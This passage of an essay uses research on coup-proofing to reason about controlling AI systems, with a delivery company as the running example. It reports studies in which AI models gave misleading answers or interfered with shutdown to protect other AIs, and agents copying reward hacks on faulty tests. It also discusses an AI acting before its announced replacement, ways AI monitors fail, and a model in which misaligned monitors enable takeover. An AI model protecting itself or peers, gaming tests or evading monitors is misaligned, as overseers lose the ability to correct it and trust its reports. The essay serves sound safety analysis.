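The dependent party's prospects if it complies also matter. Ukraine gave up its warheads for things it wanted, while Wagner's commanders could expect only the end of Wagner. If the managers cut the AI's computing for a week because it overspent, and restore it when the spending stops, they are doing roughly what the ministry did with shells, and the system can end the shortage by obeying. If they announce that they will replace it on 1 July, it gains nothing by obeying, and a system that wanted to keep running would have until 30 June to act, with its computing, accounts and access to the booking systems still in place. The managers would do better to remove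 those before they announce the date.

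## Rival forces that check one another

A shortage of shells or aircraft parts takes weeks or years to stop an army, but a second armed force near the palace can oppose a coup within hours. Rulers who distrust their soldiers have therefore often kept one, and Wagner partly served this purpose in Russia. Counterbalancing means setting up armed forces outside the regular military's command so that each can resist the other. The political scientist Erica De Bruin gives presidential guards, militarised police and militias as examples in Hamilton College's *How to Prevent Coups D'Etat*, an interview about her book of the same name. These forces can reach the places that plotters have to seize, whereas a border guard with all its posts 500 kilometres from the capital would be little use against a coup, whoever commanded it.

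Many countries also divide their forces simply to share out the work. Dworschak (2020), in *Jumping on the Bandwagon*, calls this differentiation. India has many separate security forces although its army is unlikely to stage a coup. It needs large mechanised forces to deter Pakistan and lighter, more mobile units to fight insurgents. Under President Habib Bourguiba, Tunisia likewise had three well-trained army brigades and a separate police force to deal with unrest. The brigades exercised together, which rulers who fear coups usually discourage. When the government called in the army against uprisings in 1978 and 1984, the soldiers did the job, though they resented it.

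Dworschak found that soldiers in forces divided by task were less likely to defect to an uprising. Earlier studies had found that counterbalancing makes such defections more likely, although in one of them a moderate amount made them less likely. Rulers who fear coups usually divide the army, restrict training and promote officers for loyalty, and Dworschak attributes the increase in defections to this combination, not to the division itself. Soldiers trained to fight an uprising expect to defeat it, so they have less reason to change sides.

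The delivery company might use one AI to plan routes and another to pay the carriers. If neither checks the other's work, this is only a division of labour. The payments AI acts as a counterweight if it can refuse an order that looks wrong and reports the refusal directly to the managers.

### Fewer successful coups, but no fewer attempts

Quinlivan's three regimes had all survived, but De Bruin (2021) says in *6+1 Questions* that she also included rulers who fell. She used more than 2,200 sources, including government documents and coup participants' memoirs, to document the security forces of 110 countries over fifty years. She recorded each force's supervision, staffing, equipment and deployment to identify those able to resist the army.

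De Bruin (2018), in *Preventing Coups d'état*, reports that coup attempts are less likely to succeed against rulers who counterbalance the military with rival armed forces. But these rulers do not face fewer attempts, and creating a new force raises the odds of an attempt in the following year.

Whether a new force makes the ruler safer overall depends on the size of these effects. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a ruler faces a 4% chance of a coup attempt each year and that half of all attempts succeed, which gives a 2% yearly risk of losing power. A rival force that reduced the success rate from a half to a quarter would lower the risk to 1%. If creating the force doubled the chance of an attempt in the first year, and the force was not yet ready to fight, the risk that year would be 4%. The ruler would need two years with the finished force to make up for the extra danger of building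 it.

De Bruin considers two ways a rival force could defeat a coup. It might make plotting harder, because officers of a single army can meet without arousing suspicion, while the heads of separate forces rarely meet. Or it might give some soldiers a reason to resist. Plotters can promise to preserve a presidential guard's pay and privileges, but once in power, they will have good reason to disband a force that the old ruler could call on to fight them. This is a commitment problem, which arises when a party that expects to grow stronger cannot credibly promise to keep today's terms. The guard fights because it expects to lose from a successful coup whatever the plotters promise.

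De Bruin studied sixteen coup attempts closely, twelve that failed and four that succeeded. According to The Strategy Bridge's *#Reviewing How to Prevent Coups d'État*, she found that the commitment problem and the threat of resistance mattered much more than coordination problems. Her cases include Daniel arap Moi in Kenya, King Hassan II in Morocco and Manuel Noriega in Panama, where rival forces affected the outcome. She also checked whether rulers who counterbalance simply have weaker armies, which might be worse at coups, but army strength was only weakly related to counterbalancing and to coup success.

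Resistance can also turn a coup into a civil war. De Bruin compares two coups in the Dominican Republic, a bloodless one in 1963 and one in 1965 that became a civil war. Coup attempts seldom lead to civil war, but an armed counterweight makes this more likely.

### The danger of announcing a rival

Ghana's president, Kwame Nkrumah, lost power in February 1966 while building up forces to protect himself. According to an extract in The Page 99 Test's *Erica De Bruin's How to Prevent Coups d'État* (2020), he had asked parliament for a new militia, officially to help Rhodesia win independence but also to counter the army, and was rumoured to be planning to enlarge his presidential guard again. Army officers took these plans as evidence that he meant to replace them.

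The worked example of the general and the ruler shows why the period before a rival force is ready is dangerous. A general of strength 4 had an 80% chance of beating the ruler's guard, and was barely willing to stay loyal at those odds. Suppose the ruler announces a rival force, and the news lowers the general's status quo benefit from 0.3 to 0.2. The general now stays loyal only if a revolt has a 70% chance of success or less. A rival force of strength 0.72, fighting alongside the guard, would reduce that chance to just under 70%. Until the force can fight, the chance is still 80%, so the general revolts.

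The kind of force seems to matter too. When De Bruin separated the data by type, she found that new militias and new intelligence services raised the risk of a coup attempt in the following year, but she found no significant link for presidential guards or militarised police. Siaka Stevens in Sierra Leone and Fidel Castro in Cuba created militarised police and stayed in power, while Modibo Keita formed a militia in Mali and was overthrown by soldiers in 1968. Ghana fits the pattern less well, because Nkrumah's presidential guard was among the forces that alarmed the army.

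De Bruin believes that new forces provoke coup attempts, but acknowledges that her data cannot rule out that rulers already in danger may be more likely both to create a new force and to face a coup. Two other studies make this a serious possibility. *Civil-Military Relations in the Aftermath of Coups* (Kyzym, 2025) finds that dictators increase counterbalancing after a failed coup. *When to Expect a Coup D'État* (Gassebner, Gutmann and Voigt, 2016) finds that countries with previous coups are particularly prone to new ones. If both findings hold, new forces would tend to appear shortly before further coup attempts even if they did not provoke those attempts.

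Kyzym tries to explain how dictators manage to add rival forces when the army might retaliate. The study, which uses Sierra Leone and Turkey as examples, compares how security forces changed after failed coups with how they changed over the same period where no coup had failed, and finds a moderate difference. A failed coup gives the ruler an opportunity because the officers most likely to object are often dead, in prison or out of a job. After the 2016 coup attempt, for example, President Erdoğan purged the Turkish armed forces. The result shows that rulers choose this moment, but it does not measure how much safer it is than any other.

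### Why the studies disagree

Powell (2012), in *Determinants of the Attempting and Outcome of Coups d'état*, concluded from worldwide data for 1961 to 2000 that counterbalancing deters coups. Sudduth points out that the result depends on how Powell measured counterbalancing. Where paramilitary forces were large compared with the regular army, there were fewer attempts and fewer of them succeeded. The number of separate military organisations made no difference to attempts or their success.

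Böhmelt and Pilster (2015), in *The Impact of Institutional Coup-Proofing on Coup Attempts and Coup Outcomes*, argue that dividing the military lowers the risk of a coup until there are about two equally strong organisations, after which the risk may rise again. Their data for 1975 to 1999 support this for coup attempts but not for whether attempts succeed, which is almost the reverse of De Bruin's finding.

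| Study | Measure of counterbalancing | Coup attempts | Success of attempts |
|---|---|---|---|
| De Bruin | Forces outside military command that could resist a coup | No fewer; more in the year after a new force | Lower |
| Powell | Size of paramilitary forces relative to the army | Fewer | Lower |
| Powell | Number of military organisations | No effect | No effect |
| Böhmelt and Pilster | Division into rival military organisations | Fewest with about two equal forces | No clear effect |

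The studies cover different years and use different statistical methods, but the measures alone could explain much of the disagreement. In a simple count of organisations, a country with an army of 100,000 and a presidential guard of 2,000 has two forces, the same as a country whose guard has 60,000. But the small guard may be the better protection if it is in the capital and the large one is on the border. De Bruin's data are designed to record this difference, which is a reason to give her result on success more weight than results based on a simple count.

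Other coup researchers remain doubtful. Gassebner, Gutmann and Voigt tested 66 suggested causes of coups in more than three million statistical models, using monthly data from 164 countries, and found no reliable link to coups for most of them. They call the evidence on coup-proofing mixed. In a review of De Bruin's book, Gutmann writes that this study left him "unimpressed" with counterbalancing as a way to prevent coups, and that he would like to see whether her result on coup success holds with other measures. But the study looked only at whether coups occur, and De Bruin finds no benefit there either.

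Albrecht's *The Myth of Coup-proofing* examines coup-proofing in general, including counterbalancing. In the Middle East and North Africa, coups became rarer between 1950 and 2013, but a ruler's risk of falling to one did not decline with time in office. Plotters struck either soon after a change of power or when a ruler had stayed so long that his authority was fading. Albrecht therefore thinks that coup-proofing delays coups without removing the danger. This is consistent with Quinlivan's long-lived regimes, because a ruler can survive for decades at a constant risk if the risk is low or he is lucky.

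Researchers who say that counterbalancing "reduces coups" may mean attempts, successes or both. Powell (2017), for example, cites De Bruin's work as evidence that coup-proofing makes coups less likely, although De Bruin's finding is about whether coups succeed. Making coups less likely to succeed is very useful to a ruler even if it doesn't deter attempts, but the ruler still has to expect them.

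### Setting one AI to guard another

The delivery company could run a second AI that checks the logistics AI's orders and blocks suspicious ones. The monitor can read every message, which no manager has time to do. The company has an advantage over Nkrumah, because it can install the monitor before it gives the logistics AI any accounts to misuse.

De Bruin's mechanism, however, depends on the guard's own interests. If the logistics AI took over the company's accounts, a second copy of the same model might lose nothing, because it would have the same goals, so far as it had any. Keeping the two copies from exchanging messages would make a joint plan harder, but in De Bruin's cases barriers to coordination mattered less than the guard's interests. A model from another developer is more likely to have different goals, though it still might not oppose a takeover.

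Some recent experiments suggest that AI systems may protect the systems they are supposed to judge. Potter and colleagues (2026), in *Peer-Preservation in Frontier Models*, tested eight models from American and Chinese developers. They told each model about its past dealings with another AI, without asking it to protect that AI. All eight sometimes disobeyed their instructions and tried to keep the other AI running, for example by giving misleading answers or interfering with the shutdown. The models did this more often for partners that had been cooperative, in up to 99% of trials, but they also did it for partners they recognised as uncooperative. Fortune's *AI models will secretly scheme to protect other AI models* (2026) describes models that inflated another system's scores to keep it above the shutdown threshold.

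*Peer-Preservation in LLMs* repeated the experiments with five of the models and confirmed the behaviour, but found that they protected a human employee facing dismissal about as much as an AI facing shutdown. The models may be imitating the way people stand up for colleagues rather than showing loyalty to other machines. Either way, a monitor that has been told a bad report will get the logistics AI taken out of service may write a more favourable one. The company's managers could reduce this risk by having the monitor judge single orders without telling it what depends on the verdict.

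### Cheating that spreads

AI agents that work together can also influence one another when they aren't trying to protect a colleague. Vaid (2026), in *Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking*, ran 17 experiments with 20,111 agents based on six leading models. Reward hacking means passing a test by exploiting a flaw in how it is marked. Vaid gave each agent a programming problem with one faulty test, which every correct solution would fail. The instructions forbade writing code just to satisfy the tests, so an honest agent could either submit correct code and fail or report the fault.

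When agents worked alone, 7% cheated. Vaid then put agents in teams that kept a shared record of everyone's submissions, marked as accepted or rejected. In the first round, when the record was still empty, 33% cheated. Vaid traced most of the increase to a sentence telling the teams that the system would accept code that passed the visible tests. Among single agents who read this sentence, 30 of 68 cheated, compared with 4 of 68 team members who had an empty record but weren't shown the sentence.

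Once the record contained an accepted cheat, 94% of the agents that saw it also cheated, compared with 4% of those that saw only honest work. The models differed greatly. A single accepted cheat raised GPT-4.1's cheating rate from 9% to 86% and GPT-5.6 Terra's from 17% to 58%, while Claude Opus 5.5 reported the faulty test in all 84 trials where it saw a cheat. Vaid cites another 2026 study in which an earlier Claude model copied cheats much more often than an OpenAI model did, so which models copy cheats most may depend on the task.

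Vaid's main explanation is that agents took acceptance as permission, which many gave as their reason. The record also showed them how to pass when no honest solution could. Both probably contributed. With an audit note that the acceptance had been reversed, copying fell from 96% to 68%, but most agents still cheated.

Catching the cheats did not stop cheating from spreading either. In one experiment, an AI reviewer read each submission and approved only 1 of 172 cheats. Even so, 59 of the 172 agents that then saw a cheat in the record, nearly always marked as rejected, cheated themselves. The company would therefore do better to hide rejected work from the other agents, although Vaid did not test this.

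The same experiment gives some reason for optimism about monitors. The reviewer ran on the same model as the agents it reviewed, yet it rejected nearly every cheat. A model that cheats when solving a problem can evidently reject the same cheat when reviewing. But unlike some of the models in Potter and colleagues' experiments, the reviewer was not deciding whether another system would be shut down.

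Vaid also built networks of 256 agents, each of which could see the work of six neighbours, and planted one persistent cheater in each network. No work was marked as accepted. On the first problem, the share of agents cheating rose from 11% in the first round after the planted cheat to 30% three rounds later. Of the agents with a cheating neighbour, 44% cheated, compared with 2% of the rest. The cheating did not carry over to a second problem, on which all 3,055 agents obeyed the rule. In another experiment, however, 70% of agents that had seen an accepted cheat cheated again on a new problem in the same conversation, compared with 32% of those whose first record had been empty.

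Warnings from honest agents helped most when they came early. After a teammate's warning, 20% of agents cheated if the record did not show whether the earlier cheat had passed, compared with 82% if it already marked the cheat as accepted. In a separate test where the record never showed whether a cheat was accepted, one cheater led 61 of 80 agents to cheat. This fell to 12 of 80 after one warning and 2 of 80 after two. De Bruin's soldiers resist because they expect to lose from a coup, while these agents had nothing obvious to gain or lose by warning the others. Vaid planted the honest agents who gave the warnings, so these figures show how much a warning can reduce cheating, but not how often agents would give one.

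Reports from less controlled settings vary. Vaid cites a case in which research agents told the rest of their group about a cheat but had no way to stop it. The Cooperative AI Foundation's *Lessons from Recent Multi-Agent Safety Incidents* describes an incident in which agents used a message board to share ways of cheating. There is no evidence so far that any of them tried to report or stop the others. The foundation suggests that only agents already looking for ways to cheat were likely to find the board, in which case the honest ones may not have known about it.

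Vaid's results come from programming problems with one faulty test, and most of the agents ran on a single OpenAI model, so it would be unwise to apply the percentages to a logistics system. But the results do show that how a model behaves when tested alone can be a poor guide to how it behaves in a group. A company that tested its monitors one at a time could miss this.

### When the monitors come from the same population

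Mohseni models AI systems that monitor a population they belong to. The population contains aligned and misaligned variants, and variants that keep more resources spread faster. An aligned variant leaves people a share of its resources, say 0.2, and keeps 0.8. A misaligned one leaves them nothing, but loses some or all of its resources if a monitor detects it. If monitors detect it half the time and it then loses everything, it keeps 0.5 on average, less than the aligned variant's 0.8, so the misaligned variants die out.

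In general, misaligned variants spread only if the chance of detection, multiplied by the fraction they lose when detected, is smaller than the share that aligned variants give up. The loss can come from a monitor that confiscates resources, a developer that retires the model, or customers who stop using it.

Monitors drawn from the population will sometimes be misaligned too, and Mohseni assumes that misaligned monitors detect nothing. If 30% of the population is misaligned, only 70% of monitors can detect anything, and the chance of detection falls from 0.5 to 0.35.

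| Misaligned share of the population | Chance of detection | A misaligned variant keeps, on average | An aligned variant keeps | Which spreads faster |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 0.50 | 0.50 | 0.80 | Aligned |
| 30% | 0.35 | 0.65 | 0.80 | Aligned |
| 60% | 0.20 | 0.80 | 0.80 | Neither |
| 80% | 0.10 | 0.90 | 0.80 | Misaligned |

The tipping point is therefore 60%. Below it, misaligned variants die out, and above it they take over, because each one that joins the monitors makes the rest safer. The formula for the tipping point is

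1 − (share left to people) / (fraction lost when detected × detection rate when all monitors are aligned),

which here gives 1 − 0.2/(1 × 0.5) = 0.6. If a misaligned variant lost only half its resources when detected, the tipping point would fall to 20%. If it lost everything but honest monitors detected it only 30% of the time, the tipping point would be about 33%. More generous aligned variants also lower it, since they keep less and so grow more slowly.

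A population could cross such a threshold quickly if its members imitated one another as Vaid's agents did. Mohseni's variants have fixed types, so the misaligned share changes only as some variants grow faster than others. Vaid's agents changed their behaviour within a few rounds without being retrained. But the threshold assumes that bad monitors never report anyone, and the military evidence gives a reason to question that. A presidential guard with no affection for the ruler may still fight the army if it expects to suffer from the army's victory.

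Suppose misaligned variants have conflicting goals, so each can gain by exposing the others, and as monitors they detect other misaligned variants 40% as often as aligned monitors do. If aligned monitors detect them with probability 0.5, the chance of detection in a population made up almost entirely of misaligned variants would be 0.4 × 0.5, or 0.2, which is just enough to cancel their advantage. Any relative detection rate above 40% would prevent a takeover, whatever their starting share. Copies of one model with a single shared goal would lack this reason to expose one another.

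Mohseni advises drawing monitors from outside the population they monitor. The chance of detection then stays at 0.5 however many variants are misaligned, and the tipping point disappears. For the delivery company, this could mean human inspectors or a model from another developer. Human inspectors are slow and may miss more as the AI improves. A model from another developer would be faster, but it might be less independent than it seems if it learned from the same data or from the first model's output.

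## What the restrictions cost in performance

Rival forces and monitors take people, equipment and time away from the real work, and other restrictions make a force worse at that work. An army's performance is best measured by its effectiveness, meaning how well it fights given its resources. Victory is a poor guide to effectiveness. In *Explaining Military Effectiveness* (2011), the political scientist Caitlin Talmadge points out that Germany's armies fought well in both world wars but lost, while the Soviet army fought badly against Finland in 1939–40 but won.

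### Promotion, training, command and information

Talmadge argues that a modern army needs units that hold together, soldiers who have mastered basic tactics, and commanders who can act on their own initiative and coordinate with one another. Rulers strengthen or weaken all of these through four practices. *Different Threats, Different Militaries* (Talmadge 2016) compares the choices of a ruler who mainly wants to win wars with those of one who mainly fears a coup.

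| Practice | Ruler who wants to win wars | Ruler who fears a coup |
|---|---|---|
| Promotion | Promotes officers who perform well and removes those who don't | Promotes loyal officers and demotes or punishes able ones |
| Training | Holds frequent, realistic exercises for small and large units | Restricts exercises |
| Command | Lets commanders in the field decide, under one clear chain of command | Keeps decisions at the top and divides authority |
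| Information | Encourages units to talk to one another and to political leaders | Limits communication in every direction |

Each restriction makes sense as protection against a coup, because a general who can move three brigades by night to surprise an enemy can also use them to seize the palace. Talmadge disagrees with Quinlivan's view that threatened rulers foster expertise, because in her cases rulers who feared coups often held it back. If that is the usual pattern, protection against coups reduces fighting power more than Quinlivan's list implies.

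Restrictions on armies reduce their performance in different ways. A commander who has to ask headquarters before attacking a gap in the enemy's line may get the answer after the gap has closed. When two commanders share authority over the same soldiers, they may give conflicting orders. Units that have never exercised together have to learn in combat how to combine tanks, infantry and artillery.

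*Trading coups for civil war* (Powell 2014) gives Libya as an example of how restrictions on an army can hurt its performance. Qaddafi would not let the regular army form divisions, so its commanders had to improvise them in the field during the war with Chad in the 1980s. Libya lost badly despite having far more advanced weapons. In Zaire, the air force accidentally bombed its own side's ground troops during the Shaba conflicts of the late 1970s.

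Close control does not always do this kind of damage. Hitler and David Ben-Gurion, Israel's first prime minister, both personally kept tight control over their officers and had very effective armies. Argentina's army under the junta was free of civilian interference and performed poorly. Talmadge concludes that what rulers do to an army matters more than how much they interfere with it.

### Two pairs of enemies

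To test this, Talmadge looked for wars between states alike in most of the things that might affect how well they fought. North and South Vietnam had populations of the same size, almost the same level of economic development and similar colonial histories. South Vietnam also had massive American aid and, if anything, more to lose, but its army fought worse for most of the war. Its leaders generally followed the practices in the table's last column, while the North's leaders interfered just as much but in ways that improved their army.

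South Vietnam's leaders spared one unit, the 1st Division, the worst of these practices. In the war's major battles, it fought about as well as North Vietnamese units. This is better evidence than the comparison between the two countries, because the division had the same government, allies and enemy as the rest of the South's army. However, the leaders may have given more freedom to a division that was already good, or to commanders they already trusted.

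In the second pair, Iran was richer than Iraq and had three times as many people, while Iraq had stronger allies and more and better weapons. Both governments restricted their armies severely, and neither could use its advantages. The war began in 1980, and its first six years were mostly a bloody stalemate. Iran's best troops early on came from the old regular army, which had trained with the Americans under the Shah. They showed noticeably more tactical skill than the revolutionary volunteers.

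Powell (2017) recounts in *Leader Survival Strategies and the Onset of Civil Conflict* that Saddam Hussein reversed nearly all of his restrictions after Iranian forces came within about 100 kilometres of Baghdad by 1986. He enlarged the Republican Guard, which had protected him from the army, and sent it to the front. Its units received advanced training and changed officers less often, which made it easier for them to coordinate. A new force, the Special Republican Guard, stayed in Baghdad in case of a coup.

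In *The Puzzle of Personalist Performance*, Talmadge (2013) uses declassified documents and new histories of the Iran-Iraq War to show that Iraqi forces became quite effective during the war. After it ended, Saddam worried about his own officers again, and Iraq fought badly in 1991 and 2003.

National culture and wealth cannot explain such a quick improvement, because neither changes much in a few years. Other explanations are possible, since the Guard also grew, and soldiers may fight harder when the enemy is close to their capital. The relapse is difficult to judge because in 1991 and 2003 Iraq was fighting the United States, which would have beaten it anyway. A better clue is that in 1991 some Iraqi units surrendered at first contact while others stood and fought. Talmadge presents the Iraqi article as a way of developing the theory, which is a reasonable use of one country's history.

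### Casualties, defeats and a laboratory

Pilster and Böhmelt (2011), in *Coup-Proofing and Military Effectiveness in Interstate Wars, 1967–99*, compared the two sides in each battle and found that the more a country coup-proofed relative to its opponent, the worse it fought. Sudduth explains that they measured the number of attackers killed for every defender killed, so a higher score means a less effective attack. An attacker that loses 300 soldiers and kills 200 scores 1.5.

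Talmadge warns that deaths alone can mislead, since an army may lose few soldiers because it is skilful or because it runs away. The ratio of losses to kills helps, but it can also mislead. Suppose an attacker loses 50 soldiers and kills 10, and the other 2,000 defenders surrender. The ratio is 5, which looks terrible even though the attack succeeded completely.

In *Civil-military Pathologies and Defeat in War*, Narang and Talmadge (2018) found that regimes which coup-proof are substantially less likely to win wars against other states, even after allowing for regime type and material resources. They avoided the common shortcut of judging relations between a government and its army by whether the country has had a recent coup. They point out that in 1991 neither the United States nor Iraq had had a recent coup, but for opposite reasons. American officers accepted a strong norm against seizing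 power, while Saddam had purged anyone who might have been able to.

Chicago Policy Review's *Healthy Civilian-Military Affairs* summarizes a study in which researchers answered thirteen questions about each country at war, such as whether an intelligence service watched the army. It reports that armies which excluded officers for reasons other than merit were about three times as likely to be defeated. The existence of paramilitary forces had no significant effect.

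That last result seems to conflict with Pilster and Böhmelt's. Their index of coup-proofing is based on the number and size of the armed ground forces that could resist a coup, so it mainly measures rival forces, and they found that these are associated with worse fighting. Both results could be right, since an army can lose more soldiers than it should and still win the war. But the evidence that choosing officers for loyalty does harm is stronger than the evidence that keeping a second force does. For the delivery company, this would be a reason to prefer a capable AI with a monitor to a less capable AI that the managers trust.

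In a laboratory experiment, each group's leader picked a general to fight a war whose outcome affected everyone's earnings. In some groups the general could overthrow the leader, while in others the leader kept the position or faced elections. Leaders who could be overthrown were more likely to choose loyal generals over able ones, or to rotate generals before any gained enough experience to be dangerous.

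In the experiment, the fear of being overthrown was enough to make people accept a worse commander, even though nobody disagreed about the enemy. In McMahon and Slantchev's model, by contrast, coups result from disagreement about the enemy, and rulers always hire the ablest general. The experiment cannot show how much fighting power real armies lose, because its designers set the generals' abilities themselves.

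### Weak armies or weak regimes

The main doubt about the statistics is that regimes with reason to fear a coup may have weak armies anyway. They are often poor, divided and badly run, and any of these problems could both make a ruler fear a coup and cause the army to lose. *Empirical Global Games of Regime Change* (2026) finds that weaker regimes tend to do more coup-proofing, and suggests that governments may adopt it because they are already vulnerable. Wealth is a particular concern because economically developed states consistently outfought less developed ones in hundreds of battles between 1898 and 1987, and coups are more common in poor countries.

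Talmadge (2015) argues in *The Dictator's Army* that regimes under serious threat of a coup tend to adopt practices that waste military power, while regimes without that threat are freer to adopt better ones. This raises the question of whether the practices themselves reduce performance, beyond the effect of whatever made the ruler fear a coup.

Narang and Talmadge control for wealth and regime type, but this only accounts for differences that somebody has measured. Comparing North and South Vietnam accounts for several differences at once, since the two countries were about equally developed. Comparisons within one army account for more, because they hold the country roughly constant. The 1st Division served the same South Vietnam as the army's other divisions, and Iraq was much the same country in 1987 as in 1985. These cases make it hard to believe that the practices do no harm, but there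 are too few of them to estimate how much harm to expect.

Russia's failure to overrun Ukraine in 2022 is weaker evidence that such restrictions reduce performance. One explanation for the failure is that President Putin had spent years protecting himself from the army by tolerating corruption, purging disloyal officers, promoting inept loyalists and dividing the forces, and that he then micromanaged the campaign. Russia's military branches cooperated poorly and the army took heavy losses. But it also faced strong resistance from well-supplied defenders, and there was no Russian army without these practices for comparison.

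### Rebellions, allies and terrible weapons

A ruler who weakens the army to prevent a coup may face a rebellion instead. In a 2014 article on 49 African states from 1970 to 2000, Powell estimated the chance that an armed conflict causing at least 25 deaths in a year would begin. With other factors at typical values, the yearly chance was 1.1% for a country with one effective ground force, 1.8% with two, 3.2% with three and 5.9% with four. If those chances stayed the same for ten years, the risk of at least one new conflict would be about 10% with one force and 46% with four.

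Restrictions on armies reduce their performance partly because the best troops don't fight. Zaire's president Mobutu refused to send his well-trained presidential division against rebels and left the fighting to a neglected regular army. Government troops also become less effective as they fight farther from the capital, and *Capital gains* (2026) argues that the size of this loss depends on how much the regime counterbalances the army with rival forces.

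Powell's 2017 article tests the idea on 107 countries under authoritarian rule between 1971 and 2011, leaving out coups that earlier data had counted as civil conflicts. Coup-proofing made rebellion more likely only where the risk of a coup was high. For a heavily coup-proofed country, the yearly chance of a new conflict was 1.5% at low coup risk, 2.7% when the chance of a coup attempt was 10%, and 5.8% when it was 20%.

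Iraq in 2014 shows both kinds of loss. Prime Minister Nuri al-Maliki had replaced experienced officers with loyal ones, and an American general complained that some of them did not know the cities they were sent to. When about 800 Islamic State fighters advanced on Mosul, as many as 30,000 Iraqi soldiers reportedly fled. Maliki also had some 10,000 well-trained special forces under his direct control. That August, amid rumours of a coup, they spread out across Baghdad to protect his position. Saddam had sent his guard to the front in 1986, when Iran could have toppled him, but Islamic State posed much less of a threat to the capital.

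Powell's later result changes how the earlier one should be interpreted. If coup-proofing always ruined an army's ability to fight rebels, it should have raised the risk of rebellion even where coups were unlikely. It seems that much of the apparently lost strength still existed, but the ruler was afraid to use it. Cause and effect are uncertain here too, because a ruler who expects a rebellion has a reason to create more forces.

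Rulers can make up for a weak army in other ways. In *Recouping after Coup-Proofing*, Brown, Fariss and McMahon (2016) found in worldwide data from 1970 to 2001 that regimes that had coup-proofed their armies were more inclined to seek allies and to pursue chemical, biological or nuclear weapons when they faced outside threats. They call this strategic substitution, and it means a coup-proofed country may be safer than its army's performance suggests.

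The substitutes also have drawbacks off the battlefield. A ruler who relies on an ally instead of the generals becomes dependent on a foreign government, which can ask for favours or refuse to fight. Nuclear weapons bring back the problem of the strong guardian in a worse form, since somebody has to guard them. They may also lead neighbours to start nuclear programmes of their own.

### A diversion that needs five approvals

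The delivery company could repeat all four military practices. Using a less capable model because managers trust it more resembles promoting officers for loyalty, and leaving out a skill resembles restricting their training. Requiring a second signature resembles moving command from the field to headquarters, and banning messages between agents limits the information they can share.

The figures here are invented to show how the losses in performance add up, because the military studies contain no percentage that would apply to software. A company could replace them with its own figures by recording how long managers take to answer and how often they make mistakes.

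Suppose a motorway closes with forty lorries heading towards it. The AI has to cancel one carrier, hire another, rent warehouse space for the night, pay for it all and send customers new delivery times. Each step takes the AI one minute, so it can finish in five minutes on its own. If a manager has to approve every step and takes twelve minutes to reply, the job takes 65 minutes, and the AI spends 60 of them waiting. An AI ten times as fast would finish only four and a half minutes sooner. Approvals therefore waste a larger share of the AI's speed as it becomes more capable.

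Wrongful refusals also compound over the steps of a plan. If the manager wrongly refuses 2% of sound requests, about one in ten plans with five sound steps will fail (1 − 0.98⁵), as will about one in three plans with twenty.

In return, the manager catches some of the AI's mistakes. If each step has a 1% chance of being harmful and nobody checks, about 5% of plans include a harmful step. A manager who catches 80% of harmful steps cuts this to about 1%. The company could also ask for approval of only the two most expensive steps, or of the whole plan at once. Reading a whole plan might take the manager twenty minutes, and the manager might catch only 60% of harmful plans because there is more to read.

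| What the manager approves | Time taken | Sound plans that fail | Plans in which a harmful step goes through |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 5 minutes | 0% | 5% |
| Every step | 65 minutes | 10% | 1% |
| The two most expensive steps | 29 minutes | 4% | 3% |
| The whole plan, once | 25 minutes | 2% | 2% |

The value of approving every step depends on how much damage a harmful step would do. Suppose an hour's delay costs the company £60 and a failed plan costs £400. Over a hundred plans, approving every step costs about £6,000 in delays and £3,600 in failed plans, and prevents about four harmful ones. It therefore saves money only if a harmful plan costs more than about £2,400 on average. Approvals would not be worthwhile if the usual mistake was a duplicate booking for £100, but they would be if it could empty the company's account.

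Plans change, so approving the whole plan once is less attractive than it looks in the table. If the warehouse turns out to be full, the AI must either ask again or do something the manager never approved. The armies in Talmadge's first column deal with this by letting field commanders decide within the limits of their orders. The manager could similarly let the AI spend up to £20,000 on replacements that day, using only carriers the company already knows, and ask to see anything beyond that.

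These averages also apply only when somebody is at work. If the motorway closes at eleven at night and the next manager arrives at seven, the first approval alone takes eight hours.

### Lapsed permits, spare systems and missing skills

A chip sits idle when its licence arrives late. With thirty-day licences, a chip needs about twelve renewals a year. If one renewal in fifty comes a day late, the chip loses about a quarter of a day each year, or less than 0.1% of its time. With daily licences and the same rate of lateness, it loses about seven days, or 2%. Shorter licences let people stop the AI sooner but leave chips idle for more of the year. The loss would feel much larger if every chip were due for renewal on the same day and the regulator's computers failed, because all the chips would be idle at once.

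Monitors and reserves take resources from the main system. If the company can afford 100 units of computing and the monitor uses 20, the logistics AI has 80 left. It may lose less than a fifth of its usefulness, since the last 20 units may add little. A complete second logistics system costs far more, but it would also keep the lorries moving if the first one broke down, so only part of its price is a cost of control.

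Performance also depends on the quality of what the company holds back. Saddam at first moved his most skilled soldiers from the army into the Republican Guard, and a company might likewise use its best model to monitor a worse one. In a crisis, the managers would have to decide whether to move the better model to the main task, as Saddam did, or keep it as a monitor, as Maliki did.

Leaving out a skill does little harm to performance if the AI seldom needs it, but skills support one another. Suppose the company leaves out knowledge of how payments work, to stop the AI from moving money. Its staff can pay the carriers, but the AI may then fail to notice a forged invoice. A missing skill also takes time to restore. Managers can suspend an approval rule within minutes of a motorway closing, while retraining a model would take far longer than the emergency would last. Wrongly omitting a skill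 is therefore more harmful than wrongly imposing an approval rule. But omission is valuable as a safeguard partly because managers can't abandon it as easily on a busy afternoon.

Finally, the people who hold the supply make mistakes. An AI that needs permits from five offices stops whenever any one of them fails. If each office is unavailable for one hour in every thousand, and they fail independently, the AI loses about 44 hours a year, compared with about 9 if it needs only one permit.

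The number of signatures required can matter more than the reliability of each regulator. Suppose each of three regulators is unavailable 1% of the time. If all three must sign a licence, about 3% of renewals are held up. If any two are enough, the figure falls to 0.03%.

Users who find these delays intolerable may look for substitutes, as the rulers in Brown and colleagues' work did. A dispatcher with forty lorries stuck on a motorway and an hour to wait for five approvals might paste the problem into an unrestricted AI on a personal phone and follow its advice. The restrictions would still slow the company's own AI, but an AI the company did not control would be making its most urgent decisions.

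## Whether dependence lasts as capability grows

A dispatcher who turns to an unrestricted AI has found a way round the company's restrictions, and the restricted AI may look for one too. People who doubt that dependence will last usually argue that an agent with its own goals gains from having other sources of whatever its controllers can withhold, and that it can more easily find, make or steal such sources as it becomes more capable. They conclude that the controllers' leverage shrinks as the agent becomes more dangerous, which is when they need it most.

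Mohseni makes a similar argument, in which the loss of leverage is an assumption and not something the model proves.

### Whether AI would want another supplier

The first step depends on what kind of goal the AI has. A logistics AI that only has to deliver Friday's parcels gains nothing from a data-centre contract that starts next month, but one that has to maximise the company's profits indefinitely gains from almost anything that keeps it running. Agents with very different goals would find the same things useful, such as resources and staying in operation, which is known as instrumental convergence. This is an argument about what would help an agent, so it needs evidence about how AI systems behave.

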